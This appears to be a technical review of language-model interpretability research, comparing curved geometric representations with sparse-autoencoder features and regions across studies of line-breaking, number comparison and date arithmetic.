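A patch can combine two natural states into an unnatural one. On a circle of radius 1, the state at 0° is (1, 0) and the state at 90° is (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the first state and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce such states unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods, including patching learned directions and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and found that each moved activations away from their natural distribution.

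An intervention that creates an unnatural state can still support a claim about the model's overall behaviour if later layers are unaffected by the unnatural part, or respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. The danger is that the state could activate units that ordinary inputs leave inactive.

To show this, Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the total activity of three hidden units is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each B state to turn it into an A state.

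| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention changes both B states to class A. In the first case, the change depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the network normally recognises an A, even though it appears to confirm that the added direction carries the class.

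The side effects may also appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.8 switches the first altered state to a third class, C, which the same signal would never produce from a natural state. Researchers who tested the intervention only with weaker signals would miss this.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues propose searching for directions to patch while penalising altered states that lie far from the average of natural states with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. In simulated data, directions that produced less unnatural states also transferred better to new classes. But an average of natural states can itself be unnatural. In their small network, the average of the two natural A states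 activates none of the hidden units, so the network assigns it to class B.

Steering along a curve reduces the risk of unnatural states, but only in the components that the curve describes. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation for a prompt whose answer was Wednesday to the point for Friday, they changed 64 components and left the rest as they were. Each part is close to natural, but the model may never produce the two together. Comparing the complete steered activations with those from prompts whose answer is Friday would show how much they differ.

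## Three language-model computations traced step by step

Steering a model along a curve can change its answers even if the model doesn't calculate with the curve. A more direct test is to find the attention heads and MLP neurons that read the curved activations and work out what they compute. Researchers have done this for breaking lines in fixed-width text, finding the larger of two numbers, and adding months or days to a date. All three models have curved activations for the quantities involved, but they use the curves differently.

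### Counting characters in a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width, so a model that continues such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line, which ends with "also called", already has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line, though a shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the line width, the current line's length and the remaining space.

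Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a one-dimensional curve that twists through a six-dimensional subspace containing 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who used only the probe could have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

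Attention heads in the first two layers build most of this curve. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the newline token that ended the previous line. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough estimate of the character count, at about four characters per token with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. The estimate from five heads in the first layer had an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with 11 heads across both layers.

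Two interventions tested whether the model uses the activity in these dimensions. In the ablation test, Gurnee and colleagues set the components along the curve's main directions to zero. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. Removing the same number of random directions did not produce this pattern. In the substitution test, they took the "aluminum" prompt, subtracted the average activation for its true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

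### Measuring the space left by rotation

To predict where a line ends, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores at newline tokens on a second curve. An attention head can make this comparison. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position, and attends most to the position whose key has the largest dot product with the query.

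In the residual stream, the vector for a count is only weakly aligned with the vector for the same line width, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate the curves formed by the count and width vectors so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width (cosine near 1). These heads therefore attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no alignment of this kind.

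A simplified version with two circles shows how this works. Suppose the position on one circle advances by 2° per character and on the other by 10°, for both the count i and the width k. The head rotates the query forward by the equivalent of five characters. Its score is then

cos(2°(k − i − 5)) + cos(10°(k − i − 5)),

which depends only on the number of characters left, k − i.

| Characters left | Slow circle | Fast circle | Score |
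|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| 15 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| 23 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.19 |
| 41 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The same head works for lines of 50 and 120 characters. The slow circle alone barely distinguishes 5 characters left from 15, and the fast circle alone can't distinguish 5 from 41. The rise in the last row resembles the ripples that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku's activations. The rise matters little because attention depends exponentially on the score. If the model multiplies scores by 10, the newline's weight relative to other tokens is about a thousand times smaller at 1.31 than at 2.00.

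In Haiku, the first of three boundary heads in one layer gives an ambiguous estimate of the space left, because its outputs for 5 and 17 characters left are similar. Its output changes most when there are 0–10 or 15–20 characters left, while the second head's changes most at 10–20 and the third's at 5–15. The sum of the three outputs forms an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, with a distinct point for each number of characters left. Ablating these two dimensions again mainly affected newline prediction, and substituting a different number of characters left changed the decision in the "aluminum" prompt.

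### Why one dimension would not suffice

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model doesn't store the count on a straight line. The first is that a dot product then couldn't show how close the count is to the line width. If the count and the width were each a distance along one direction, their dot product would be proportional to i × k. With 45 characters written, it would be 2,250 for a width of 50 and 4,500 for a width of 100, even though the second line has much more room left. Rotation avoids this problem but needs at least two dimensions.

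This argument isn't decisive, because a head that also had access to a constant could subtract. The dot product of (i, 1) and (1, −k) is i − k, which rises steadily as the line fills up. The second reason, resolution, seems stronger. Suppose each character moves the activation one unit along a ray, and all other activity adds a fixed length of 10 at right angles to it. The model rescales activations to a standard length before each layer reads them, so a layer has to tell counts apart by the angle between their activations. The angle between counts of 1 and 2 is about 5.6°, but between 149 and 150 it is only 0.03°. A curve that keeps bending can separate neighbouring counts about equally well along its whole length.

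Giving each count its own direction would also separate the counts, but it would take 150 dimensions. Six dimensions are a compromise, and the ripples result from fitting many distinguishable points into so few dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derived similar ripples from word statistics without assuming that they were useful. But in line-breaking, at least, the extra bends help keep the counts distinguishable.

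### A flat boundary for the final decision

Late in the network, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found that these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions and that their curves bend only moderately, perhaps because both cover a small range. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary computed from the average activations had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time it scored a place where the line should break higher than a place where it shouldn't.

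Gurnee and colleagues also used their knowledge of the heads to produce an error. In records of changes to source code, some heads involved in counting attend to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The result supports their account of which heads count, but the experiment doesn't test the shape of the curve.

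The best evidence that the model uses the curve's shape comes from the boundary heads' weights, because the rotation combines several coordinates. The substitution test alone is weaker evidence, since it changed all six coordinates together and would have worked even if each count had its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the next word has more than one token.

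### How far the pattern extends

Evidence from open models is valuable because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B when they asked it to write, for instance, a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One has its largest output early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output peaks just before the sentence reaches its target length.

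The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lay on aligned curves, as in Haiku. The researchers only observed this alignment, and their patches replaced whole activations, so the experiment gives causal evidence about where the model stores length but not about the role of the curvature.

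In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the pattern in other ordered quantities, using two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, and found that it held only in part. For bracket nesting depth and table column, one principal component explained more than 90% of the variance between average activations. Python indentation needed two or three components, and table rows needed one to four. The size of numbers, measured in powers of ten, needed four or five, and the averages followed no clear order.

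Even the successful cases differ from line-breaking. Their average activations lie along one component and so form a nearly straight line, whereas the character counts in Haiku curve through six dimensions. In one Gemma model, the averages for bracket depths of 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction and only depth zero stood apart, so the main component may mostly distinguish tokens inside brackets from tokens outside them. Probes identified the depth of new tokens only 53–57% of the time, although chance is about 9%.

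Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head distorts the distances between the averages. For indentation, the largest distortion was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The heads with the most distortion kept the values in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's heads distorted distances almost as much but did not keep the values in order. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged and would score zero, so a low score doesn't rule out heads like those in Haiku. Their patches tested only whether a probe could still read the quantity, not whether the models use these directions to produce their outputs.

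### Comparing two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. It answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve in layer 13, but the model seems to ignore most of this curve in the task. The researchers looked for the part of the activations that affects the answer.

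Their patches copied activity from one prompt to another. For example, they ran the model on 99 and 61, then copied part of the activation for 99 into a run on 12 and 61. The patched model answered 12. The copied activity apparently carried the information that the first number was larger, and the model then gave the first number in its own prompt. The model therefore works out which position holds the larger number before it retrieves the number itself.

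Hindupur and colleagues describe the comparison in four steps:

1. In layer 13, the model encodes the size of each number along a single direction at that number's position.
2. One attention head in layer 14, head 14, attends to the first number whatever its value. It copies the number's size to the second number's position, along a new direction v₁.
3. The residual stream adds this copy to the second number's own encoding along v₂. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the pair of numbers becomes a point in a plane.
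4. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to particular regions of this plane, and some of them compare the numbers within a limited range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into an answer that holds for all the numbers.

If each coordinate were the base-10 logarithm of its number, for instance, the pair 60 and 10 would lie at (1.78, 1.00). Every pair whose first number is larger would lie on the same side of the diagonal. A single neuron could determine which side a pair is on from the difference between its coordinates, but Qwen uses two layers to do this.

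The table gives the share of 400 test cases in which a patch produced the intended answer, judged by the answer's first digit. The columns show which number differed between the two prompts.

| Patched activity | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | Not tested |
| Whole activation at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | Not tested |
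| v₁, in the copying head's output | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₂, at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole activation at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

The plane has only two of the activation's 3,584 dimensions, but patching it worked almost as well as patching the whole activation. Moving activity around the plane also changed the answer as the account predicts. When the researchers held the 12 neurons at their original values, patching the plane worked much less well.

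The 94% result is weaker evidence for the first number's direction in layer 13 than it appears. Patching the whole activation makes the same change along that direction, yet it produced the intended answer only 7.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch in GPT-2 when a patch worked through a dormant pathway. Hindupur and colleagues found the direction by searching for one that produced the desired answers, and acknowledge that such a search can find shortcuts. The evidence for v₂ doesn't have this weakness, because v₂ is the top principal component of the undisturbed activations. The copying head and the 12 neurons also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the search alone.

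The researchers say they have shown sufficiency but not necessity. Changing activity in the plane is enough to change the answer, but the model might still compare numbers correctly without the plane, by another method that could involve the curve. The results show that the model can make this comparison with one coordinate per number.

With three numbers, the model seems to repeat the procedure. At the second and third numbers, it computes whether the current number is the largest so far, and an attention head at the end of the prompt attends to the position of the largest number. The evidence is weaker here, because patches that changed one number often shifted the scores for the possible answers without changing the model's answer.

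### Adding months with ordinary arithmetic

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same method for days of the week and hours of the day. Months lie on a circle in the model, so rotation would have been another plausible method. August, the eighth month, is at 240° on a circle of 12, and six months are a turn of 180°. The sum, 420°, is the same as 60°, the position of February.

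They located the addition by learning which directions carry each quantity at the last token of the prompt. When they changed the month or the number of months to add just before the MLP neurons of layer 18, the answer changed accordingly in more than 95% of cases. Just after these neurons, changing the month was much less effective, but changing the result directly worked nearly 100% of the time. The neurons of layer 18 therefore seem to combine the two inputs. But at the last token, the circle of months does not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition.

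Patching between different kinds of question gives the clearest evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result for six months after August into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Results of 9 and 21 also remained distinct, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of 12. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, the copied result was the right sum in 63% of interventions, so many of its errors occur when it converts the sum to a month.

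The model does use circles to add, but they have periods of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers. These circles are like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers in GPT-J. The table compares four of them with a circle of period 12.

| Period | Position of 8 | Turn for 6 | Result | Sums with this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on |
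| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 and so on |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34 and so on |
| 12 (not used for the sum) | 240° | 180° | 60° | 2, 14, 26 and so on |

The model has to multiply coordinates to add angles, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Llama's MLP neurons can do this because each one passes a weighted sum of the activation through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. In about 17 of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified, one sum depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour, and the other depends mainly on the amount to add. In one neuron, the first sum is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neurons form one group for each period, and the output vectors within a group add up to a vector that points to the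 correct angle.

These 28 neurons are about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The fast circles help distinguish neighbouring answers. When the researchers removed just the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to the months next to the right one.

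Feucht and colleagues also steered the circles directly by setting each angle to match a different sum, and the model's answers shifted to the corresponding month, day or hour. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, which could produce activations unlike any the model normally has. The patches between questions are better evidence because they used results the model had computed itself.

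This account covers one model and only the addition of a stated amount. It doesn't explain how the model converts "August" into 8 or 14 into "February", and the circle of months might play a role in either conversion. But it helps explain why manifold steering worked on the same model, since Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28, after the model had done the addition and the circle of answers had appeared.

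### Training a model on its geometry

If a model calculates with a particular shape, making its activations fit that shape more closely might improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), using Llama 3.1 8B on month arithmetic and line-breaking. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards correct outputs, with a method that never evaluates outputs and instead moves the average activation for each value towards an ideal position, such as one of several evenly spaced points on a circle.

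For month addition, they trained the circles for the starting month and the number of months to add, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The training questions had sums up to 24, and the test questions had sums up to 96. For line-breaking, they first confirmed that Llama has a helix-like curve for the character count in layer 5. Removing the three dimensions that contain the curve greatly increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained the activations to fit an ideal helix.

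| Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training on geometry | Original model with improved geometry patched in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct month answers | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% | 37.3% |
| Average line-break error, in characters | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 12.9 |

Training on geometry worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the month task and somewhat less well on line-breaking. But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles or helix into the original model, its performance barely changed. For the month task, copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. So the cleaner shape alone doesn't explain the gain, and the training must have changed other activity that matters more.

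They regard the results as a "functional validation" of the earlier accounts, which seems too strong. The training method gives the model the correct starting month and number of months for every question, so it also teaches the intermediate values, whatever shape represents them. In line-breaking, a better helix didn't come with better performance. The ideal helix accounted for 93% of the variance after training on geometry and only 73% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the second model made smaller errors. Training towards an equally regular shape that the model doesn't use, such as circles with a period of 7, would be a useful comparison.

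### Which part of the geometry each computation uses

Qwen's comparison needs only the order of the numbers, which one coordinate of the curve preserves, so the model can depend on position along the curve without using the curve's shape. Llama's addition does use the circular shape, because the product formula requires both the sine and the cosine on each circle. The relevant circles are those for numbers, so a researcher who had plotted only the months would have found a real circle but wrongly attributed the calculation to it.

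Haiku uses a curve at one stage of line-breaking and nearly straight representations at another. Its boundary heads rotate a curve that spans several dimensions to find how much space is left. The model then compares that space with the length of the next word. For this comparison, it represents the two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, with a flat boundary between the outcomes, which is almost the same arrangement as in Qwen. Which part of the geometry matters therefore seems to depend on what the model does with the quantity. There is good evidence that later stages use the curved shape in the case of the boundary heads and the number circles in Llama, but little evidence of this for the comparison of two numbers.

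## Geometric description or discrete features in interpretability

Researchers can describe a language model's computation as a list of separate features and the links between them, or as continuous shapes and the operations that transform them. Gurnee and colleagues described line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku in both ways, starting with the features.

Their dictionary contained 10 million features. For individual prompts, they drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others. In the prompt that should continue with "aluminum", features that track the previous line's width and the position in the current line activated features that track the distance to the end of the line. The feature with the most influence on the output responds when the next word would overrun the line. Its two largest inputs were a feature for approaching the line boundary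 and a feature for saying "aluminum". The graph traces the whole decision in terms of features, without using a curve or a rotation.

### Features compared with neurons

The choice between geometric description and discrete features resembles the choice between describing populations and describing single neurons. A feature that responds to character counts of about 35 to 55 has a tuning curve, as a neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues compare such features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular location.

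A neuron is a physical part of the brain, whereas a feature is a direction across thousands of units. The geometric and feature-based descriptions therefore both rely on the main idea of the population doctrine, and differ over how to divide up the state space. Features also depend on the analysis. An interpretability researcher who trains a second dictionary on the same model may get different features, while a physiologist who reanalyses a recording still has the same neurons. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a feature is part of the mechanism. They have to show that changing it changes the output, as they do for position on a curve.

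### How a dictionary covers a curve

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a feature's direction and each z is that feature's activity, which can't be negative. Training rewards an accurate approximation with few active features, and these two aims conflict when the activations lie on a curve. The table shows three ways to cover a circle of radius 1.

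| Features, evenly spaced | Active at once | Range each feature covers | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Up to 2 | 180° | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 30° | 0.26 |
| 36 | 1 | 10° | 0.09 |

Four features reproduce the circle exactly. At 30°, for example, the features for 0° and 90° have activities of 0.87 and 0.5. If training allows only one active feature at a time, the dictionary needs many narrow features to keep the error small. Each one looks like a separate concept, such as "angles near 60°", even if nothing in the model separates those angles from their neighbours.

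The ten features for character count in Haiku overlap, so two or three are active for most counts, and they cover wider ranges as the count rises. The activations they reconstruct closely follow the average curve for 150 counts, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The representation may not justify a division much finer than ten features, because even 150 probes, one per count, had a typical error of about five characters.

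A list of features may be the more natural description of weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary text produces almost no activations between the days' clusters. Seven features could each represent one cluster, and the list would omit only the order of the days.

### Equivalence and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the two descriptions can be equivalent. The attention heads that detect the end of a line show how. Suppose a head's score is the product cᵀMw, where c is the vector for the current count, w is the vector for the line width, and M comes from the head's weights. If the count vector is a sum of features fᵢ with activities aᵢ, and the width vector is a sum of features gⱼ with activities bⱼ, then

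cᵀMw = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀMgⱼ).

When each quantity has ten features, describing how the head compares them takes a table of 100 numbers, and describing three heads takes 300. In geometric terms, each head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of describing the heads by features a "complexity tax". They still value the feature description because a dictionary can produce a true account of a computation automatically, and finding the curve is one way to simplify that account afterwards.

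The equivalence holds only as far as the features reconstruct the activations, and the sum over pairs works because the score is linear in each vector. An MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input, so the effects of separate features on its output don't simply add up. A list of features also allows combinations that the curve rules out, such as strong activity in the features for 20 and 120 characters at the same token. If the model never produces such a combination, the list omits that fact, much as the plane that PCA finds for the three-neuron ring includes states that the neurons never reach.

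Researchers can use the geometric description only if they know which variable to plot. The number of characters in a line is easy to compute, but most of what a sentence means has no ready-made coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features for the steps that depended on meaning, such as choosing the next word.

The researchers had first tried to understand line-breaking with probes and patches alone, and made little progress. They were training probes for a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model does not represent cleanly, and they did not expect the width to appear only at newline tokens. The features gave them a starting point, but dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers understood their roles only after measuring their activity on text with controlled line widths.

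### Testing dictionaries on known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues asked how well sparse autoencoders recover curves that researchers already know about. They model an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds, of which only a few are present at a time, and distinguish three outcomes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features reconstructs the whole manifold. The group has no more features than the manifold's embedding dimension.
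- In shattering, different features cover different parts of the manifold and are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many overlapping features are active at each point, and no small group is enough.

To measure capture, they keep the few features whose directions explain most of a manifold's variance, set the rest to zero, and calculate how much of the manifold the remaining features reconstruct. They first did this on artificial data, in which 48 manifolds such as circles, spheres and helices shared a 128-dimensional space and each data point combined four of them. Their dictionaries had 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

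Capture was best with a limit of about four active features and worsened when the limit was lower or higher. The best setting was probably a compromise rather than full capture, because four of these manifolds have a combined embedding dimension of about ten on average, and a limit of four leaves roughly one active feature for each manifold.

The definition of capture is also slightly too strict, because features can't have negative activity. Two features can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three features, although its embedding dimension is two. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem about capture by assuming an idealised way of choosing the activities that allows negative values.

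They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. The manifolds included colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features had passed the embedding dimension. The restriction on negative activity is unlikely to explain this, because the margin was too wide. They conclude that current sparse autoencoders dilute manifolds, meaning that many features together contain the information about the shape, but each describes only a small part of it.

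A researcher who reads the features one at a time could therefore miss the curve. On the manifold of years, most dictionaries had some features that respond to years with a particular last digit and others that carry information about the decade. These features are still useful. One would expect a circle with a period of ten, like the ones Llama uses for addition, to produce a response that repeats every ten years, and a plot of the leading principal components might not show that circle.

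### Putting the features back together

To find which features belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues recorded whether each feature was active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after controlling for all the other features. Negative couplings are informative too, because features that cover different parts of a curve should exclude each other.

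These couplings clearly separated nine features from three known manifolds into their groups, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active when another is. The similarity of the features' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the circle of weekdays, did not separate the groups clearly. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The nine-feature test is small, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

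They also found that different dictionaries contain different features but give nearly the same arrangement of points on a given manifold. This suggests that the geometry is a property of the model, while the features depend partly on the dictionary's training run. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any dictionary that reconstructs the activations accurately has to preserve their arrangement.

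### Dividing the space into regions

A third option is to describe activations by region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers. Instead of the one flat manifold that Sadtler and colleagues fitted to motor cortex, the mixture has thousands of small flat pieces, each with its own centre:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which activations vary within that region, and z gives the position along them. A curved surface becomes a patchwork of flat pieces, and the method doesn't need to know in advance what the surface represents.

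They fitted 1,000 to 32,000 regions to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. One region contained uses of the word "National", and directions within it separated sports leagues from government committees. Another covered film genres. But the regions also split up larger concepts. Emotions, for instance, were spread over several neighbouring regions, and 61% of the regions tested shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

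Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of a typical reconstruction by regions was interpretable, weighted by the length of each part, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The two figures come from different tests. A language model judged whether a ready-made description of each sparse autoencoder feature suited the text. For positions within a region, people judged whether an activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours but not with the most distant activations in the region. The region method also splits each activation into only two parts, so fewer parts could fail.

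Their benchmark results are easier to compare. In each task, a method must find the part of the activation that carries a particular variable, such as a city's continent or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and change the model's answer by altering that part. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Supervised search for directions |
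|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

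Regions beat sparse autoencoders in every row, but the results don't show that local geometry is the reason. On the questions about places, a single factor analysis without separate regions did just as well. Shafran and colleagues take its drop to about 35% on answer position as evidence that regions matter, but PCA, which also has no regions, scored 77.9% and 74.3%. The single factor analysis may have failed because it had too few directions. Shafran and colleagues also fitted their regions to the benchmark's training examples, which is an advantage over a general-purpose dictionary.

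The steering tests moved activations towards the centre of a region, and a language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. The median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except in one of Llama's layers. Each method had its own set of target concepts, so the regions may have had easier ones. Prompting the model with the concept worked better than either method. The tests moved activations towards a point rather than along a curve, so they add nothing to the evidence from Wurgaft and colleagues about curved paths.

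Regions also work less well when concepts combine. If an activation is the sum of a vector for one of seven weekdays and a vector for one of twelve months, 19 features can describe every combination, but a method that gives each combination its own centre needs 84 centres. Relatedly, Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary of points covering a combined manifold can't also lie close to the manifold of one of the concepts. The directions inside each region reduce the problem, but ten directions can't cover many concepts at once.

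### The practical case for each description

The best argument for features is that researchers can find them without knowing what to look for. An auditor who wants to know whether a model represents something unexpected can search a dictionary of features, count the relevant ones and check when each is active. A list of shapes the auditor already suspected would be little help in that search. Bhalla and colleagues, despite their criticisms, cite uses of sparse autoencoders to debug deployed models and to find possible biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

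Such an audit has limits. The number of features depends partly on dictionary size, and Gurnee and colleagues found that some of their counting features split into versions for different line widths. A missing feature is also weak evidence that a concept is missing, because the dictionaries Bhalla and colleagues studied left about 15% of the variance unexplained.

A geometric description is most useful when the model combines several coordinates of one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues found that one attention head rotated the curve of character counts, and they correctly predicted that the model would need more such heads to produce a curved output. This would have been harder to predict from a table of links between features. Geometry may also explain why steering with a single feature often fails. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that increasing one feature pushes the activation off the curve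 instead of along it, though they did not test this directly.

Hindupur and colleagues warn against assuming that describing a shape in detail will explain a computation. Their example is Qwen, which can compare two numbers using one direction for each, even though its activations for numbers are curved. The evidence covers one task, and they expect the result to apply only to values that have an order and do not repeat. It is still a serious problem for anyone who plots a curve and then assumes that the model computes with it.

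The warning also applies to features. A dictionary might divide the numbers from 10 to 99 into dozens of overlapping features, and a researcher who studied each one would also miss that a single direction was enough. However, a list of local detectors is a good description of the neurons that make Qwen's first, limited comparisons, so the better description can change within one computation.

### Evidence that should decide the choice

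The best way to decide whether a task needs a geometric description or a list of discrete features is to look at the components that read the activation. If their weights combine several coordinates of a quantity, as in the heads that detect the end of a line, a list of features will leave out the rule that connects them. A curve through the features adds nothing if the components respond to each feature separately, without using its relation to neighbouring features.

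Researchers can also compare the two descriptions by testing predictions that only one of them makes. According to the rotation account, a head should respond similarly 40 characters into a 50-character line and 110 characters into a 120-character line, because ten characters remain in both cases. A table of links between features could contain any values for the two cases. If the responses match across many such pairs, including pairs not used to build the account, the geometric description captures a regularity that the table only lists. If the responses differ in ways that particular features predict, the features are the better explanation.

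For steering, a fair comparison would give every method the same target concepts and changes of the same size, and would include prompting as a baseline. For auditing, researchers could train an unusual behaviour into a model and see whether people who don't know about it find it soonest by reading individual features, groups of features or regions. Accurate reconstruction alone can't show which method is better for either purpose, because a dictionary and a curve can reproduce the same activations equally well.
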